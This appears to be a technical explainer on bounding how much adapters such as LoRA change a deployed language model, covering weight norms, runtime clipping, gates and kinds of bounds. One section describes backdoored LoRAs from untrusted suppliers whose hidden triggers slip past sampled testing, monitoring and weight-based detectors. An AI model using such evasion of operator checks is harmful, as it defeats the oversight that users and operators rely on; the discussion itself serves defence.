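# Bounding how much an adapter can change a deployed model's behaviour

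## Adapters, and what a bound on their effect can mean

An adapter is a small trained module that engineers add to a language model while the model's own weights stay frozen. Adapters are a cheap way to specialise a model, because one large network, the base model, can serve a hospital, a law firm and a software company at once, each through its own adapter. An adapter is meant to change the model's outputs on its own task, but it may also change them elsewhere. A bound on the adapter's effect is a statement that the change stays below some amount. Bounds differ in what they measure, which inputs they cover and what supports them, so two claims of "a small effect" may mean quite different things.

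### From tokens to probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Most current language models are transformers, and *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes them in the way that is most convenient for thinking about adapters. An embedding table first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers whose length may be in the hundreds for a small model and the tens of thousands for a large one. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position.

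The stream then passes through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention part moves information between positions, so the vector for "bank" can pick up information from "river" three words earlier. The feed-forward network, or MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. Each part reads the stream and adds its result back. The residual stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the original embedding and everything that earlier layers have added.

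After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the final vector into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between logits. The software picks a token using these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

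Because the stream is a sum, whatever an adapter adds at layer 3 stays in the stream and is part of every later layer's input unless one of those layers cancels it.

### Three forms of adapter

*Adapters* (2023), which describes a software library of the same name, uses "adapter" for any method that is both parameter-efficient and modular. Three forms of adapter matter here.

The oldest of the three is the bottleneck module, which Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019), in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, inserted into the language model BERT. The module takes a vector h of d numbers, projects it down to m numbers, applies a nonlinear function f, projects the result back up to d numbers and adds it to h:

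h′ = h + U f(Dh)

Leaving out the bias terms, D is the m × d matrix that shrinks the vector, and U is the d × m matrix that expands it. Each transformer layer has two such modules, one after the attention part and one after the feed-forward part. Training starts with D and U close to zero, so at first the module passes its input through almost unchanged. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, the adapted model scored 80.0 against 80.4 for full retraining, with new parameters equal to 3.6% of the model for each task. Houlsby and colleagues also trained new layer-normalisation parameters for every task, so a full count of the changes to the model includes those too.

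LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, adds to a weight matrix instead of inserting a module. Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced it in *LoRA* (2021). Where the base model computes Wx, the adapted model computes

y = Wx + sBAx

If W has d rows and k columns, then A is r × k and B is d × r, with the rank r much smaller than d or k. The scale s is a constant, α/r in the original paper. Take d = k = 4 and r = 1, so that W has 16 entries, A is a row of four and B is a column of four. Let A = (1, 0, 0, −1), let B be the column (0, 2, 0, 0), and let s = 0.5. For the input x = (3, 1, 1, 1), Ax is 2, BAx is (0, 4, 0, 0), and the adapter adds (0, 2, 0, 0) to the output. For any input, a rank-one LoRA adds a multiple of one fixed vector, and the input determines only the size and sign of that multiple.

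The saving grows with the size of the weight matrix. In GPT-3, whose internal vectors have 12,288 entries, a square weight matrix holds about 151 million numbers and a rank-4 update holds 98,304. Hu and colleagues start B at zero, so the update is zero before training.

An operator can either merge a LoRA into the base weights, storing W + sBA as a single matrix, or keep the two terms separate. Merging adds no time per request. The servers that *InfiniLoRA* (2026) describes keep the terms separate. They compute the base term for a whole batch of requests together, then add to each request the update from its own adapter. This is more useful for limiting an adapter's effect, because the operator can measure the added term on each request, shrink it or leave it out. A merged matrix no longer contains that term as a separate quantity.

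The third form is a side path that computes a vector outside the base model's weights and writes it into the hidden state. A recent example is the Engram Adapter, which Hou and Wang (2026), in *When to Adapt*, attached to four of the 36 layers of the model Qwen3-4B. It looks up the last few tokens of the text in a set of tables filled during training, turns what it finds into a vector called mem, and adds that vector to the hidden state u:

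u′ = u + α · g · mem

Here α is fixed at 0.2 and g is a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that the adapter computes from the input. If none of the recent token patterns matches an entry filled during training, mem is zero and the adapter adds nothing, unlike a standard LoRA, which has no such off state.

These designs are more alike than they look. *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2021) rewrites bottleneck modules, LoRA and several relatives as one operation that applies a change Δh to a hidden vector h. The designs differ in how they compute Δh, where they apply it and how they combine it with h. This shared structure helps anyone who wants to limit an adapter, because each of the three forms adds a vector to an activation at some site. He and colleagues note in a footnote that the formula describes only the hidden vector that the adapter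 modifies directly, and that every later one changes indirectly.

### Why operators add them, and what they want left alone

The most obvious reason to use adapters is storage. Hu and colleagues calculated that 100 adapted versions of GPT-3 would take about 354 GB with LoRA, against 35 TB as full copies. One server can also hold a base model and many customers' adapters, which Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* lists among the operational reasons to prefer LoRA. According to *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), enterprise clouds have thousands of adapters on a shared base. Adapters are also easy to withdraw. The serving system in *MinT* (2026) treats each trained LoRA as a numbered revision, checks its compatibility before loading it, and can roll it back if something goes wrong.

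Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training*, a guide for app developers, suggests an adapter when the on-device model has to become an expert in a subject, keep to a particular style, format or policy, or work without the long prompts that slow each request. (According to a reply in *Adapter Training Toolkit*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, Apple no longer supports adapters from version 27 of its operating systems onward.) The guide also tells developers to train a separate adapter for each version of the base model. Similarly, a bound established for an adapter on one version does not carry over to the next.

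Operators want an adapter to leave roughly everything outside its task unchanged. A hospital's adapter, for example, should improve answers about medicine without affecting translation, arithmetic or the refusal of dangerous requests. Freezing the base weights does not guarantee this. Houlsby and colleagues write that their model has "perfect memory of previous tasks", which is true in the sense that the operator can remove the adapter and recover the earlier behaviour, but this does not protect requests that pass through the adapter. Hou and Wang point out that most adapters are always on, meaning that the learned change applies to every input, including those outside the task. These are called out-of-domain inputs, and most of the interest in bounding adapters concerns them.

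### Four levels of change

An engineer can compare the adapted model with the base model at four levels.

| Level | What to compare | A usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | W and W + sBA | Spectral norm of sBA: the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector |
| Activations | The vector at a site, with and without the adapter's term | Perturbation-to-activation ratio: the norm (length) of the added vector divided by that of the activation |
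| Output distribution | The two models' probabilities for the next token | KL divergence, a distance-like quantity in nats that is zero when the distributions agree |
| Decisions or behaviour | The answers given or the actions taken | Changed-prediction rate: the share of inputs on which the answers differ |

Users care about the last row of the table, but the first is the easiest to control. Each step down the table needs its own argument, because limiting the weights does not automatically limit the quantities in the rows below.

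The vector an adapter adds to the activations, sBAx, can be no longer than the spectral norm of sBA times the length of x. If the spectral norm is 0.01 and x is no longer than 50, the added vector is no longer than 0.5. Bounding the added vector this way requires a limit on the length of x. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that in the feed-forward part of modern transformers, a small change to the weights acts much like a small shift of the activations. The result is first-order, with an error that grows as the square of the change, so it explains the effect of small updates but does not bound the effect of a given update.

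A bound on the change in activations is difficult to extend to the output distribution because the remaining layers may damp or amplify the perturbation. A proof needs a Lipschitz constant for those layers, which is the largest ratio of output change to input change that they allow. With several adapters, the perturbations also interact. In *AdapterTune*, a study of image models, Khazem (2026) derives an error bound by assuming Lipschitz constants for the loss and the final classifier and treating each block separately, but acknowledges that in practice a shift at one layer changes the input to the next adapter. Hou and Wang instead measured each stage in turn, and they say that their case rests on this empirical analysis, not on a proof. Their caution is warranted, because on one of their benchmarks 7.55% of predictions changed when the perturbation averaged about 0.08% of the hidden state's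 norm.

Whether a shift in probabilities changes the model's answer depends on the margin, the gap between the best answer's score and the runner-up's. Suppose the base model gives two answers probabilities of 0.501 and 0.499, and the adapter reverses them. The answer changes, though the KL divergence is only about 0.000008 nats. If the adapter moves the probabilities on a second question from 0.99 and 0.01 to 0.80 and 0.20, the divergence is about 0.18 nats, more than twenty thousand times as large, but the answer stays the same. A cap on KL divergence therefore limits changed answers only for questions whose margin is known to be wide enough.

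A small chance of a difference at each token becomes a much larger chance over a long output. If each token had a 0.1% chance of differing from the base model's choice, independently of the others, a 500-token reply would contain at least one difference about 39% of the time. After the first difference, the two models are continuing different texts.

Zero is the only value that carries through all four levels without further argument, because if the adapter adds nothing at any site, every later quantity is unchanged.

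### Certified, statistical and monitored bounds

The claim "this adapter changes at most 1% of answers" has no definite meaning until we specify what counts as an answer and how the model picks one. A model that samples at random will give different answers from run to run even without an adapter, so we assume that the model always gives its highest-scoring answer, both with and without the adapter. The claim can still mean three different things.

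A certified bound is a limit proved for every input in a stated set. Suppose a bank's assistant handles a fixed list of 10,000 questions. A certified bound of 1% means that at most 100 answers on that list differ from the base model's, and running both models on the entire list could prove it. Nobody can test every input when the text is open-ended, and "1% of answers" is undefined until someone specifies how to weight the possible inputs. A proof can still give a condition on each input, such as "no answer changes where the base model's margin exceeds 2". How often real questions meet that condition has to be measured.

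A statistical bound is a limit that holds with stated confidence for inputs drawn from a stated distribution. On this reading, the sentence means that, with 95% confidence, a question drawn at random from last month's traffic has at most a 1% chance of getting a changed answer. An operator can claim this after drawing 299 questions independently from that traffic and finding no changed answers. The 95% describes the testing procedure, which has at most a one-in-twenty chance of approving an adapter that changes more than 1% of answers. The claim does not cover next month's questions if they come from a different distribution, and it does not limit how much any single answer can change.

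A monitored bound is a limit on the adapter's effect, checked on the inputs seen so far, that triggers an alarm or a response when exceeded. For example, a monitored bound of 1% means that the adapter has changed the answers to no more than 1% of the requests checked so far, and that the operator will switch it off if the share rises above that. The bound doesn't predict what will happen on the next request. Checking each request requires running the model twice, with and without the adapter, but the bound doesn't depend on future inputs resembling past ones.

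None of the three is best in every case. A certificate for inputs that users rarely send may be less useful than a good sample of what they actually ask. Problems arise when someone obtains one kind and reports it as another, most often by presenting a test result as though it covered every input.

### Honest and untrusted suppliers

How useful a bound is also depends on who made the adapter. An honest supplier wants an adapter that does only its intended job. The adapter may still do harm by accident, for instance because a small, narrow training set led the update to change behaviour on unrelated tasks. Nobody designed these failures to evade testing, so a large random sample of ordinary inputs will usually reveal the common ones.

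An untrusted supplier may have built the adapter to pass tests. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker who publishes a LoRA that works normally until a hidden trigger appears in the input, and then produces whatever the attacker chose. This is realistic because people download adapters from public repositories. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that no institution reviews these adapters before users download them, and that hidden behaviour is hard to find by inspecting LoRA weights.

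The statistical reading of "at most 1%" can be true and still not help against such a supplier. If the trigger almost never occurs in ordinary traffic, the changed-prediction rate on that traffic is close to zero, and the attacker supplies the trigger later. A monitored bound counts a triggered request only after it arrives, and a single one hardly moves the average. A certified bound holds if its stated set includes inputs with the trigger, because a proof about every input in that set does not depend on the supplier's intent.

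Screening the weights before installation is a partial remedy. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues built a detector that separated every clean adapter from every poisoned one in their own benchmark, but they assume the attacker has not adapted to it. The survey also describes an attack that an earlier weight-based detector missed completely. An operator who installs a stranger's adapter because of a clean test report is relying on the supplier's honesty as much as on the test.

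## Limiting how strongly the adapter acts: weight norms, clipping and gates

An operator who does not want to rely on a supplier's honesty can cap the adapter's strength. They can limit the adapter's weights before it goes into service, shrink its contribution in the running model whenever that contribution grows too large, or use a gate to turn the contribution down or off for some inputs. These methods all act on the vector that the adapter adds at its own site, so they do not by themselves limit what happens in later layers.

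### From a weight norm to the size of the added vector

For any matrix M and any vector x,

‖Mx‖ ≤ ‖M‖₂ ‖x‖

where ‖x‖ is the length of x and ‖M‖₂ is the spectral norm of M. It follows directly from the definition of the spectral norm. For a LoRA, M is sBA. Without further knowledge of the inputs nobody can improve on this limit, because for at least one direction of x the two sides are equal.

In most current language models, normalisation limits the length of x, as the inequality requires. Each layer rescales the residual vector before using it, commonly by dividing it by the root mean square of its entries. If the vector has 4,096 entries, its rescaled length is √4096 = 64, whatever the text. If a side adapter takes this rescaled vector as input and its update matrix has spectral norm 0.01, it adds a vector of length at most 0.64. If the residual vector at that point has length 100, the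 adapter changes it by at most 0.64% of its length.

This example omits the learned weights by which normalisation layers usually multiply each entry after the division. If the largest of these weights is 3, the input may be as long as 192 and the added vector as long as 1.92. The percentage also depends on the length of the residual vector, which varies between tokens and layers. Where that length is 20 instead of 100, an added vector of length 0.64 amounts to 3.2%. The weight norm therefore bounds the length of the added vector on every input, but bounding the perturbation-to-activation ratio also requires a known minimum length for the activation.

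A similar limit holds for a bottleneck module, which adds U f(Dh). The usual choices for f, ReLU and GELU, never increase a number's magnitude, so the added vector is no longer than ‖U‖₂ ‖D‖₂ ‖h‖. If the module has bias terms, the limit must account for them too.

Computing the spectral norm of a LoRA update takes little compute, even when the full update matrix has hundreds of millions of entries. *Learn the Directions, Normalize the Gains* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that factorises the two thin matrices A and B separately, then finds the singular values of a small r × r core. For a rank-16 adapter, this core is 16 × 16.

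### Why a low rank does not mean a small norm

The rank of an update is the number of independent directions in which it can change the activation, but rank does not limit how far the update can move the activation in those directions. The rank-one LoRA from the previous section, with A = (1, 0, 0, −1), B = (0, 2, 0, 0) as a column and s = 0.5, has a spectral norm of about 1.41. If B were a thousand times larger, the rank would still be one, but the norm would be about 1,414.

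The three norms combine a matrix's singular values differently. A matrix of rank r works like r separate channels, each of which takes the input's component along one direction, multiplies it by a singular value and outputs the result along another direction. The spectral norm is the largest singular value, the Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, and the nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values. For singular values of 4 and 3, these norms are 4, 5 and 7. The spectral norm never exceeds the other two, so a cap on either also caps the spectral norm, though perhaps loosely.

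Trained adapters tend to concentrate their strength in a few directions. Tian and colleagues examined 18 rank-16 LoRAs trained on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and calculated that, on average, about two of the 16 directions effectively carried the added vector. Lowering the rank from 16 to 8 may therefore leave the strongest part of the update almost unchanged.

### Building the limit into the weights: NB-LoRA

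The simplest way to keep a norm down is to penalise it during training. In *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) penalise growth in the LoRA matrices to make summaries less sensitive to typing errors and paraphrases in the prompt. They call the penalty a proxy for stability, not a certified guarantee. Training can still produce a large norm if this lowers the task loss by more than it raises the penalty. The operator can compute the norm after training and use it as a valid bound, but does not choose its value in advance.

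NB-LoRA, short for norm-bounded low-rank adaptation, lets the engineer choose the bound first. Wang, Dvijotham and Manchester (2025), in *Norm-Bounded Low-Rank Adaptation*, compute the adapter's matrices from free matrices that the optimiser can change without restriction, in such a way that every setting of the free matrices gives an update within the limit. With d and k again the numbers of rows and columns of the base matrix, the procedure is:

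1. Training adjusts two free matrices, Ã of size r × k and B̃ of size d × r. They have the same sizes as A and B in an ordinary LoRA.
2. The method stacks the transpose of Ã on top of B̃. This gives a tall matrix with k + d rows and r columns, whose top r rows form a square block X and whose remaining rows form Y.
3. The Cayley transform converts the tall matrix into one whose columns have length one and are perpendicular to each other. It computes Z = X − Xᵀ + YᵀY, then G = (I − Z)(I + Z)⁻¹ and H = −2Y(I + Z)⁻¹, and stacks G on H. The inverse always exists.
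4. Cutting the new matrix after row k gives Aᵀ and B. The transform guarantees that AAᵀ + BᵀB = I, so A and B cannot both be large.
5. The update is 2BSA, where S is a diagonal matrix holding the prescribed limits s₁, …, s_r.

If the limits are in descending order, the update's largest singular value is at most s₁, its second largest is at most s₂, and so on. Setting every entry of S to δ caps the spectral norm at δ. To cap the Frobenius or nuclear norm, the engineer fixes a total budget and lets training divide it among the entries.

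The reason for the limit is easiest to see at rank one, where A is a single row a and B is a single column b, with ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² = 1. The update has norm 2s‖a‖‖b‖. Twice the product of two numbers is at most the sum of their squares, so the norm is at most s. Wang and colleagues use the matrix version of this inequality for higher ranks.

In the smallest possible case, the base matrix is a single number and the rank is one. Then Y is a number y, Z equals y², and the transform gives G = (1 − y²)/(1 + y²) and H = −2y/(1 + y²). If y is 0, the update is 0. If y is 0.5, G is 0.6 and H is −0.8, so the update is −0.96s. If a badly chosen training step moves y to 100, the update is only about 0.04s. The update stays between −s and s for every value of y.

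Wang and colleagues prove that NB-LoRA can produce every matrix that satisfies the prescribed limits, so it doesn't exclude any permitted update. The proof starts from any such update, with singular values σ₁, …, σ_r. For each σ_j, it finds two numbers whose squares add up to 1 and whose product is half of σ_j/s_j. Such numbers exist because σ_j/s_j lies between 0 and 1. For a ratio of 0.96, they are 0.8 and 0.6. Multiplying the update's input and output directions by these numbers gives matrices A and B that produce the update.

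The Cayley transform cannot produce every matrix with perpendicular unit columns; for example, it never yields −I. But reversing the signs of one row of A and the matching column of B leaves the product BSA unchanged, and some set of these reversals always gives a pair that the transform can produce.

Because of this completeness, the best update within the limit is always reachable, so a worse result on the task must come from the limit itself or from the optimisation. The finished update is also an ordinary low-rank matrix, so the operator can merge it into the base weights.

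### DeLoRA and the trouble with an adjustable limit

*DeLoRA* (Bini, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) uses a simpler method. It splits BA into its r rank-one pieces, divides each piece by its norm, averages the results and multiplies by λ‖W‖, where ‖W‖ is the norm of the base matrix. Each normalised piece has a Frobenius norm of 1, so the norm of the trained term cannot exceed λ‖W‖.

However, λ is a trained number, one for each adapted matrix. Bini and colleagues acknowledge that this allows an unbounded norm in theory, but report that the weights did not diverge in their training runs. A certified bound still requires fixing or capping λ.

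DeLoRA also cannot start with B at zero, as an ordinary LoRA does, because it would have to divide by zero. Instead, it starts from random matrices and subtracts a frozen copy of the initial update from the base weights, so that the two cancel at first. The total change from the original model is then the difference between two terms, each of which can be as large as λ‖W‖, so the true limit is twice as large as the formula for the trained term suggests. Wang and colleagues note that to guarantee a total limit of δ, DeLoRA has to fix its scale at half of δ, and it then reaches only part of the permitted region.

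In the NB-LoRA paper's own comparison with DeLoRA, both methods had a certified Frobenius-norm limit of 10. DeLoRA's updates reached a norm of only about 2.5, and its accuracy was about 10% lower than NB-LoRA's. When DeLoRA's scale was not fixed, its norm grew beyond the limit.

DeLoRA outscored LoRA in tests by Bini and colleagues, who developed it. On the GLUE language tasks, RoBERTa-base averaged 85.6 with DeLoRA, 84.7 with LoRA and 85.6 with full retraining. LLaMA-2-7B, trained to follow instructions, averaged 41.42 on four tests with DeLoRA and 40.19 with LoRA. A rigid limit can reduce performance. Bini and colleagues also tested a version of an earlier method, ETHER+, that fixes the limit in advance for every layer. It scored 0.624 on how closely generated images resembled their subject. Making the limit adjustable raised the score to 0.678 but weakened the guarantee.

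### What a norm limit does for learning and forgetting

The clearest benefit of NB-LoRA in the language experiments is that it tolerates a badly chosen learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Wang and colleagues adapted LLaMA-3-70B to mathematics and tested it on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The table below includes PiSSA, a LoRA variant that starts from the strongest directions of the base matrix.

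| Method | Learning rate 0.00005 | Learning rate 0.0001 | Learning rate 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 86.2 | 86.2 | training failed |
| PiSSA | 83.6 | 79.0 | 41.8 |
| NB-LoRA | 87.1 | 85.4 | 83.3 |

NB-LoRA took 185 minutes to train against 169 for LoRA, and used 69.15 GB of memory against 65.57 GB. On the smaller LLaMA-2-7B, NB-LoRA's best score at rank 128 was 60.5 against LoRA's 58.3, but at rank 16 LoRA's best was slightly higher, at 57.5 against 56.8. So in these tests the limit reduced accuracy little or not at all, and it also reduces the search for a good learning rate.

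These language experiments measured only the skills the adapters were meant to teach, so the evidence on forgetting comes from an image model. Wang and colleagues took ViT-B/16, which classifies photographs into ImageNet categories, and adapted it to recognise digits in pictures of house numbers. With LoRA, PiSSA and DoRA, the model learned the digits, but its ImageNet accuracy fell from around 80% to below 10%. Most of this loss came before the model had finished learning the digits, so stopping training early would not have prevented it. With NB-LoRA, and the update's nuclear norm capped at a tenth of the base matrix's, the model kept its ImageNet accuracy high throughout training and learned the digits about as well as with the other methods. VeRA, which has no explicit cap and trains only scaling vectors around fixed random matrices, also balanced the two tasks well.

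Capping an adapter's nuclear norm at one tenth of the base matrix's still allows a large change in a single direction. Suppose a base matrix of width 768 has 768 singular values, all equal to 1. Its nuclear norm is 768, so the adapter's can be as high as 76.8. If all of that is concentrated in one direction, the adapter stretches inputs along it about 77 times as much as the base matrix does. An operator who wants to limit the size of the added vector on every input should cap the spectral norm, which NB-LoRA also allows.

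### Shrinking an adapter after training

An operator can impose a norm limit on an adapter that somebody else trained without one. If the spectral norm of sBA is 0.05 and the limit is 0.01, dividing s by five meets the limit. The adapter will probably get worse at its task.

Tian and colleagues found the opposite in the 18 LoRAs mentioned above, which they had trained for programming, mathematics or following instructions. Their method, LoRA-Norm, keeps the directions of each trained update, evens out its singular values and then restores their original sum. Levelling singular values of 10, 2, 2 and 2 completely would give 4, 4, 4 and 4. The nuclear norm stays at 16, while the spectral norm drops from 10 to 4. (LoRA-Norm itself need not go all the way to equal values.)

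The average score rose from 68.00 to 72.08 on the adapters' own tasks and from 69.55 to 72.79 on other tasks. The mean squared length of the added vectors fell to about a tenth of its previous value, so their typical length fell to roughly a third.

Most of the improvement seems to come from this reduction. As a control, Tian and colleagues multiplied each module's update by a constant, which left the relative sizes of the singular values unchanged. They chose the constants to give the same mean squared length as LoRA-Norm. This improved the original adapters by 4.70 points on their own tasks and 2.92 points on others, so many of these LoRAs were apparently stronger than their own tasks required. The result may not extend to other training recipes. The constants also came from LoRA-Norm's output, so an operator would have to find suitable ones by testing, though trying a smaller scale takes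 little effort.

Another control shows that a norm is only a rough guide to typical behaviour. When the shrunken updates had the same Frobenius norm as LoRA-Norm's, their mean squared output was still 2.88 times as large in the median module. The length of the added vector depends on how closely actual inputs align with the directions the adapter responds to, and this alignment may differ greatly between two matrices with equal norms. The spectral-norm inequality still holds for both because it assumes the worst-case alignment.

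### Clipping in the running model

A runtime clip limits the perturbation-to-activation ratio itself. Let h be the activation at a site and d the vector that the adapter is about to add to it. The clip replaces d with

d · min(1, ρ‖h‖/‖d‖)

where ρ is the largest ratio that the operator allows. If d is shorter than ρ‖h‖, the factor is 1 and nothing changes. If d is longer, the clip shortens it to exactly ρ‖h‖ and keeps its direction. (If d is zero, the software skips the division.) With ρ at 0.5%, an activation of length 100 allows an added vector of length 0.5, so the clip multiplies the earlier vector of length 0.64 by 0.78. On a token whose activation has length 20, the allowance is 0.1 and the factor is 0.16.

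Apart from rounding error, the ratio at that site cannot exceed ρ on any input. This certified bound also holds for an adapter with a hidden trigger, because its proof doesn't depend on the adapter's weights or training. It doesn't guarantee that the model's answers stay the same. In Hou and Wang's tests, answers changed at average ratios far below 0.5%.

The bound also applies to each site separately. Suppose 36 layers each have an adapter with ρ at 0.5%, and the activations have roughly equal lengths. If all the added vectors pointed the same way, their sum could reach 18% of an activation's length, not counting the changes each one causes in later layers.

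Clipping prevents the operator from merging the adapter into the base weights, because the clipping factor depends on the input and no single matrix gives the same outputs. The server has to keep the adapter's term separate and compute two vector lengths for each token at each site. Computing these lengths takes little work compared with the surrounding matrix multiplications.

How much the clip reduces task performance depends on how often it acts. If the ratio never exceeds ρ on the adapter's own task, the clip does not affect performance there and limits only unusual inputs. An operator can look for such a value by recording the ratio on a sample of in-task requests and setting ρ just above nearly all the recorded values. If the required limit is tighter than that, it is better to train the adapter with the clip active, so that it learns to work within the limit. If a tight clip is added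 after training instead, the adapter will not have been evaluated in its clipped form.

### Kinds of gate

A norm limit or a clip applies equally to every request, whether or not the adapter is useful for it. A gate is meant to distinguish requests where the adapter helps from those where it doesn't. *LoRA on the Go* (2025), which selects adapters for each input, shows why this is needed, using adapters for creative writing, mathematics and medical questions. Each adapter did best in its own domain, and in the wrong domain the adapted model often did worse than the base model.

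"Gate" covers several mechanisms with different guarantees. The table includes constant scales as well, since engineers often use them for the same purpose.

| Mechanism | Factor applied to the adapter's term | Exactly zero? | Can the operator merge it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed scale | One constant, chosen in advance | Only if the constant is zero | Yes |
| Learned scalar | One trained number, the same for all inputs | Possible, but training rarely ends there | Yes |
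| Sigmoid gate | A number between 0 and 1, computed from the input | Never | No |
| Vector gate | A separate factor for each component, computed from the input | Depends on the function that computes it | No |
| Hard mask | Either 0 or 1 | Yes, whenever it is closed | No, if it depends on the input |

Multiplying the adapter's output by a fixed constant multiplies the limit on the added vector by the same constant. A learned scalar gives no limit until training has finished and someone reads its value.

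*GateRA* (2025) multiplies the low-rank term by a gate, a number strictly between 0 and 1 that a small neural network computes from each token's vector. Gates of this kind usually end in the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which approaches zero as z becomes very negative but never reaches it. At z = −10 it is about 0.000045, so the example adapter with a limit of 0.64 could still add a vector of length 0.00003. Such a small addition will usually make no difference, and rounding may even remove it, but the argument that an unchanged activation leaves everything after it unchanged no longer applies. Because the gate can approach 1 on some inputs, the limit that holds for every input is the same as without the gate.

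*Adaptive Utilization of Low-Rank Adaptation via Conditioned Gating* (2026) describes a vector gate that computes a separate factor for each of the r components between A and B. It does this for each token and coordinates the factors across the whole sequence. This lets the adapter use different parts of its update for different inputs, but it complicates the norm limit, because a vector gate can make the added vector larger even when all its factors lie between 0 and 1. Suppose an update has two components that contribute v and −v, so that they cancel and BA is zero. A gate with factors 1 and 0.5 leaves 0.5v. The safe limit is therefore s‖B‖₂‖A‖₂‖x‖, which may be much larger than s‖BA‖₂‖x‖.

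A hard mask can switch the adapter off completely, and it works best when the right setting is known rather than guessed. *Your LLM Knows the Future* (2025) trains a language model to predict several future tokens at once by appending special mask tokens to the text. A LoRA is active at the mask tokens and off at ordinary tokens. Each token's type is always known, so the gate makes no mistakes, and the outputs at ordinary positions remain those of the base model. For any mask that works token by token, this guarantee holds only if tokens with the adapter off do not attend to tokens with the adapter on. Otherwise, the adapter's changes reach the other tokens through attention.

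### Starting at zero

Many adapters add nothing when training begins, so the adapted model starts out identical to the base model. Khazem's AdapterTune does this by setting the bottleneck module's up-projection matrix and bias to zero, which makes the module's output zero for every input. The paper contrasts this with LLaMA-Adapter, which multiplies the adapter's contribution by a scalar gate that starts at zero.

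This guarantee is exact but applies only at the start of training. In an ordinary LoRA with B initialised to zero, the first training step leaves A unchanged and moves B away from zero. After that, the initialisation doesn't limit how far the weights can move. The benefits of zero initialisation are in training. Khazem found that results varied less between runs with zero initialisation than with small random values, although the random values gave slightly higher average accuracy in that test.

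### Training a gate to stay closed

An adapter that starts at zero needs some reason to remain near zero outside its task. Signe Talla, Grave and Jégou (2025), in *Neutral Residues*, supply one through the training loss. They add new feed-forward blocks to a language model to teach it another language, and multiply each block's output by a gate. During training, most of the text is in the new language and a tenth is in English, from Wikipedia, as a stand-in for the text on which the base model originally trained. The total loss is

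loss = language-modelling loss + α · (average absolute size of the adapter's output)

and the last term applies only to the English text. It rewards the adapter for adding nothing there. The weight α is 0.01 by default.

The gate uses the ReLU function, which returns zero for any negative number, so it can shut off the adapter completely. But ReLU has no upper limit. A gate value of 5 multiplies the adapter's output fivefold, so a norm limit on the block alone does not limit what the block adds. If the gate were capped at 1, the norm limit would also limit what the block adds.

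The following scores are for a model with one billion parameters, trained only on English and then extended to French. They measure how well each version predicts held-out text, and lower is better.

| Version | English | French |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.663 | 1.175 |
| Full retraining | 0.811 | 0.758 |
| LoRA | 0.730 | 0.818 |
| Ordinary adapters | 0.687 | 0.812 |
| Neutral Residues | 0.668 | 0.793 |

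A model trained with Neutral Residues loses very little of its English ability and learns more French than it would with LoRA or ordinary adapters, though less than with full retraining. Gemma-2B's average score on English tasks was 53.2 before training and 53.3 after training on French. Training on Hungarian instead lowered the score by 0.6 points, Danish by 1.2 and Slovak by 1.7.

The added loss term contributes little when the ReLU gate is in place. Removing the term by setting α to zero lowered the English prediction score from 0.674 to 0.673 and the average on English tasks from 47.1 to 46.4. Without the gate, penalising the output reduced forgetting but also interfered with learning French. The ReLU gate also did better than a sigmoid gate that Signe Talla and colleagues trained to tell the two kinds of text apart. The penalty only lowers an average over the training text, so it does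 not force the output to zero on any particular input, least of all on text unlike Wikipedia.

*Local Support Learning* (Ben-Kish, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) explains why a gate needs this kind of help. A gate can wrongly stay closed on the adapter's own inputs or wrongly open on others. Training on the adapter's own data reduces the first kind of error but provides no information about the second, which is the one that causes forgetting. The paper's remedy relies on the shape of the gate function.

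For each adapted weight matrix, Ben-Kish and colleagues fit one mixture of Gaussians to activations from the adapter's training data and another to activations from a small sample of generic text, at most about a million tokens. The gate opens only if the first mixture gives the activation a higher density. A Gaussian's density falls off very quickly away from its centre, so on unfamiliar inputs the broader generic mixture usually gives the higher density and the gate stays closed. When they replaced the mixtures with a neural-network classifier, the gate recognised the adapter's own inputs slightly better but was much worse at staying closed on others.

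The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with adapters for cybersecurity, chemistry and translation into Igbo. The model kept 76.6% of its earlier performance in mathematics, programming and following instructions without a gate, and 96.6% with one. Averaging the gate's decisions over neighbouring tokens raised this to 98.8%, and the adapters still learned their own tasks well.

Although the gate is a hard mask, the adapted model seldom matches the base model exactly, because each adapted matrix has its own gate. On tokens from outside the adapter's domain, a gate opened about 16% of the time, or 5% with the averaging. If each token passed through 100 gates that opened independently 5% of the time, all 100 would be closed for only about 0.6% of tokens. A single gate for the whole model would avoid this compounding, but the version that Ben-Kish and colleagues tried achieved only 50–77% of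 the improvement on the new tasks.

The gates need only 13.8 MB of extra memory, but fitting them makes training take 1.64 times as long, and the adapter adds 86 milliseconds to each pass through the model on the hardware tested. The operator cannot merge the adapter into the model's weights. Each further round of training adds its own adapter and gates, so the model takes more resources to run.

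## Limiting which directions the adapter can read

Norm limits, clips and gates control how strongly an adapter acts. An engineer can also restrict which directions of the activation the adapter can read. The adapter adds nothing in response to a direction it cannot read, however large its weights are.

### What a low-rank adapter ignores

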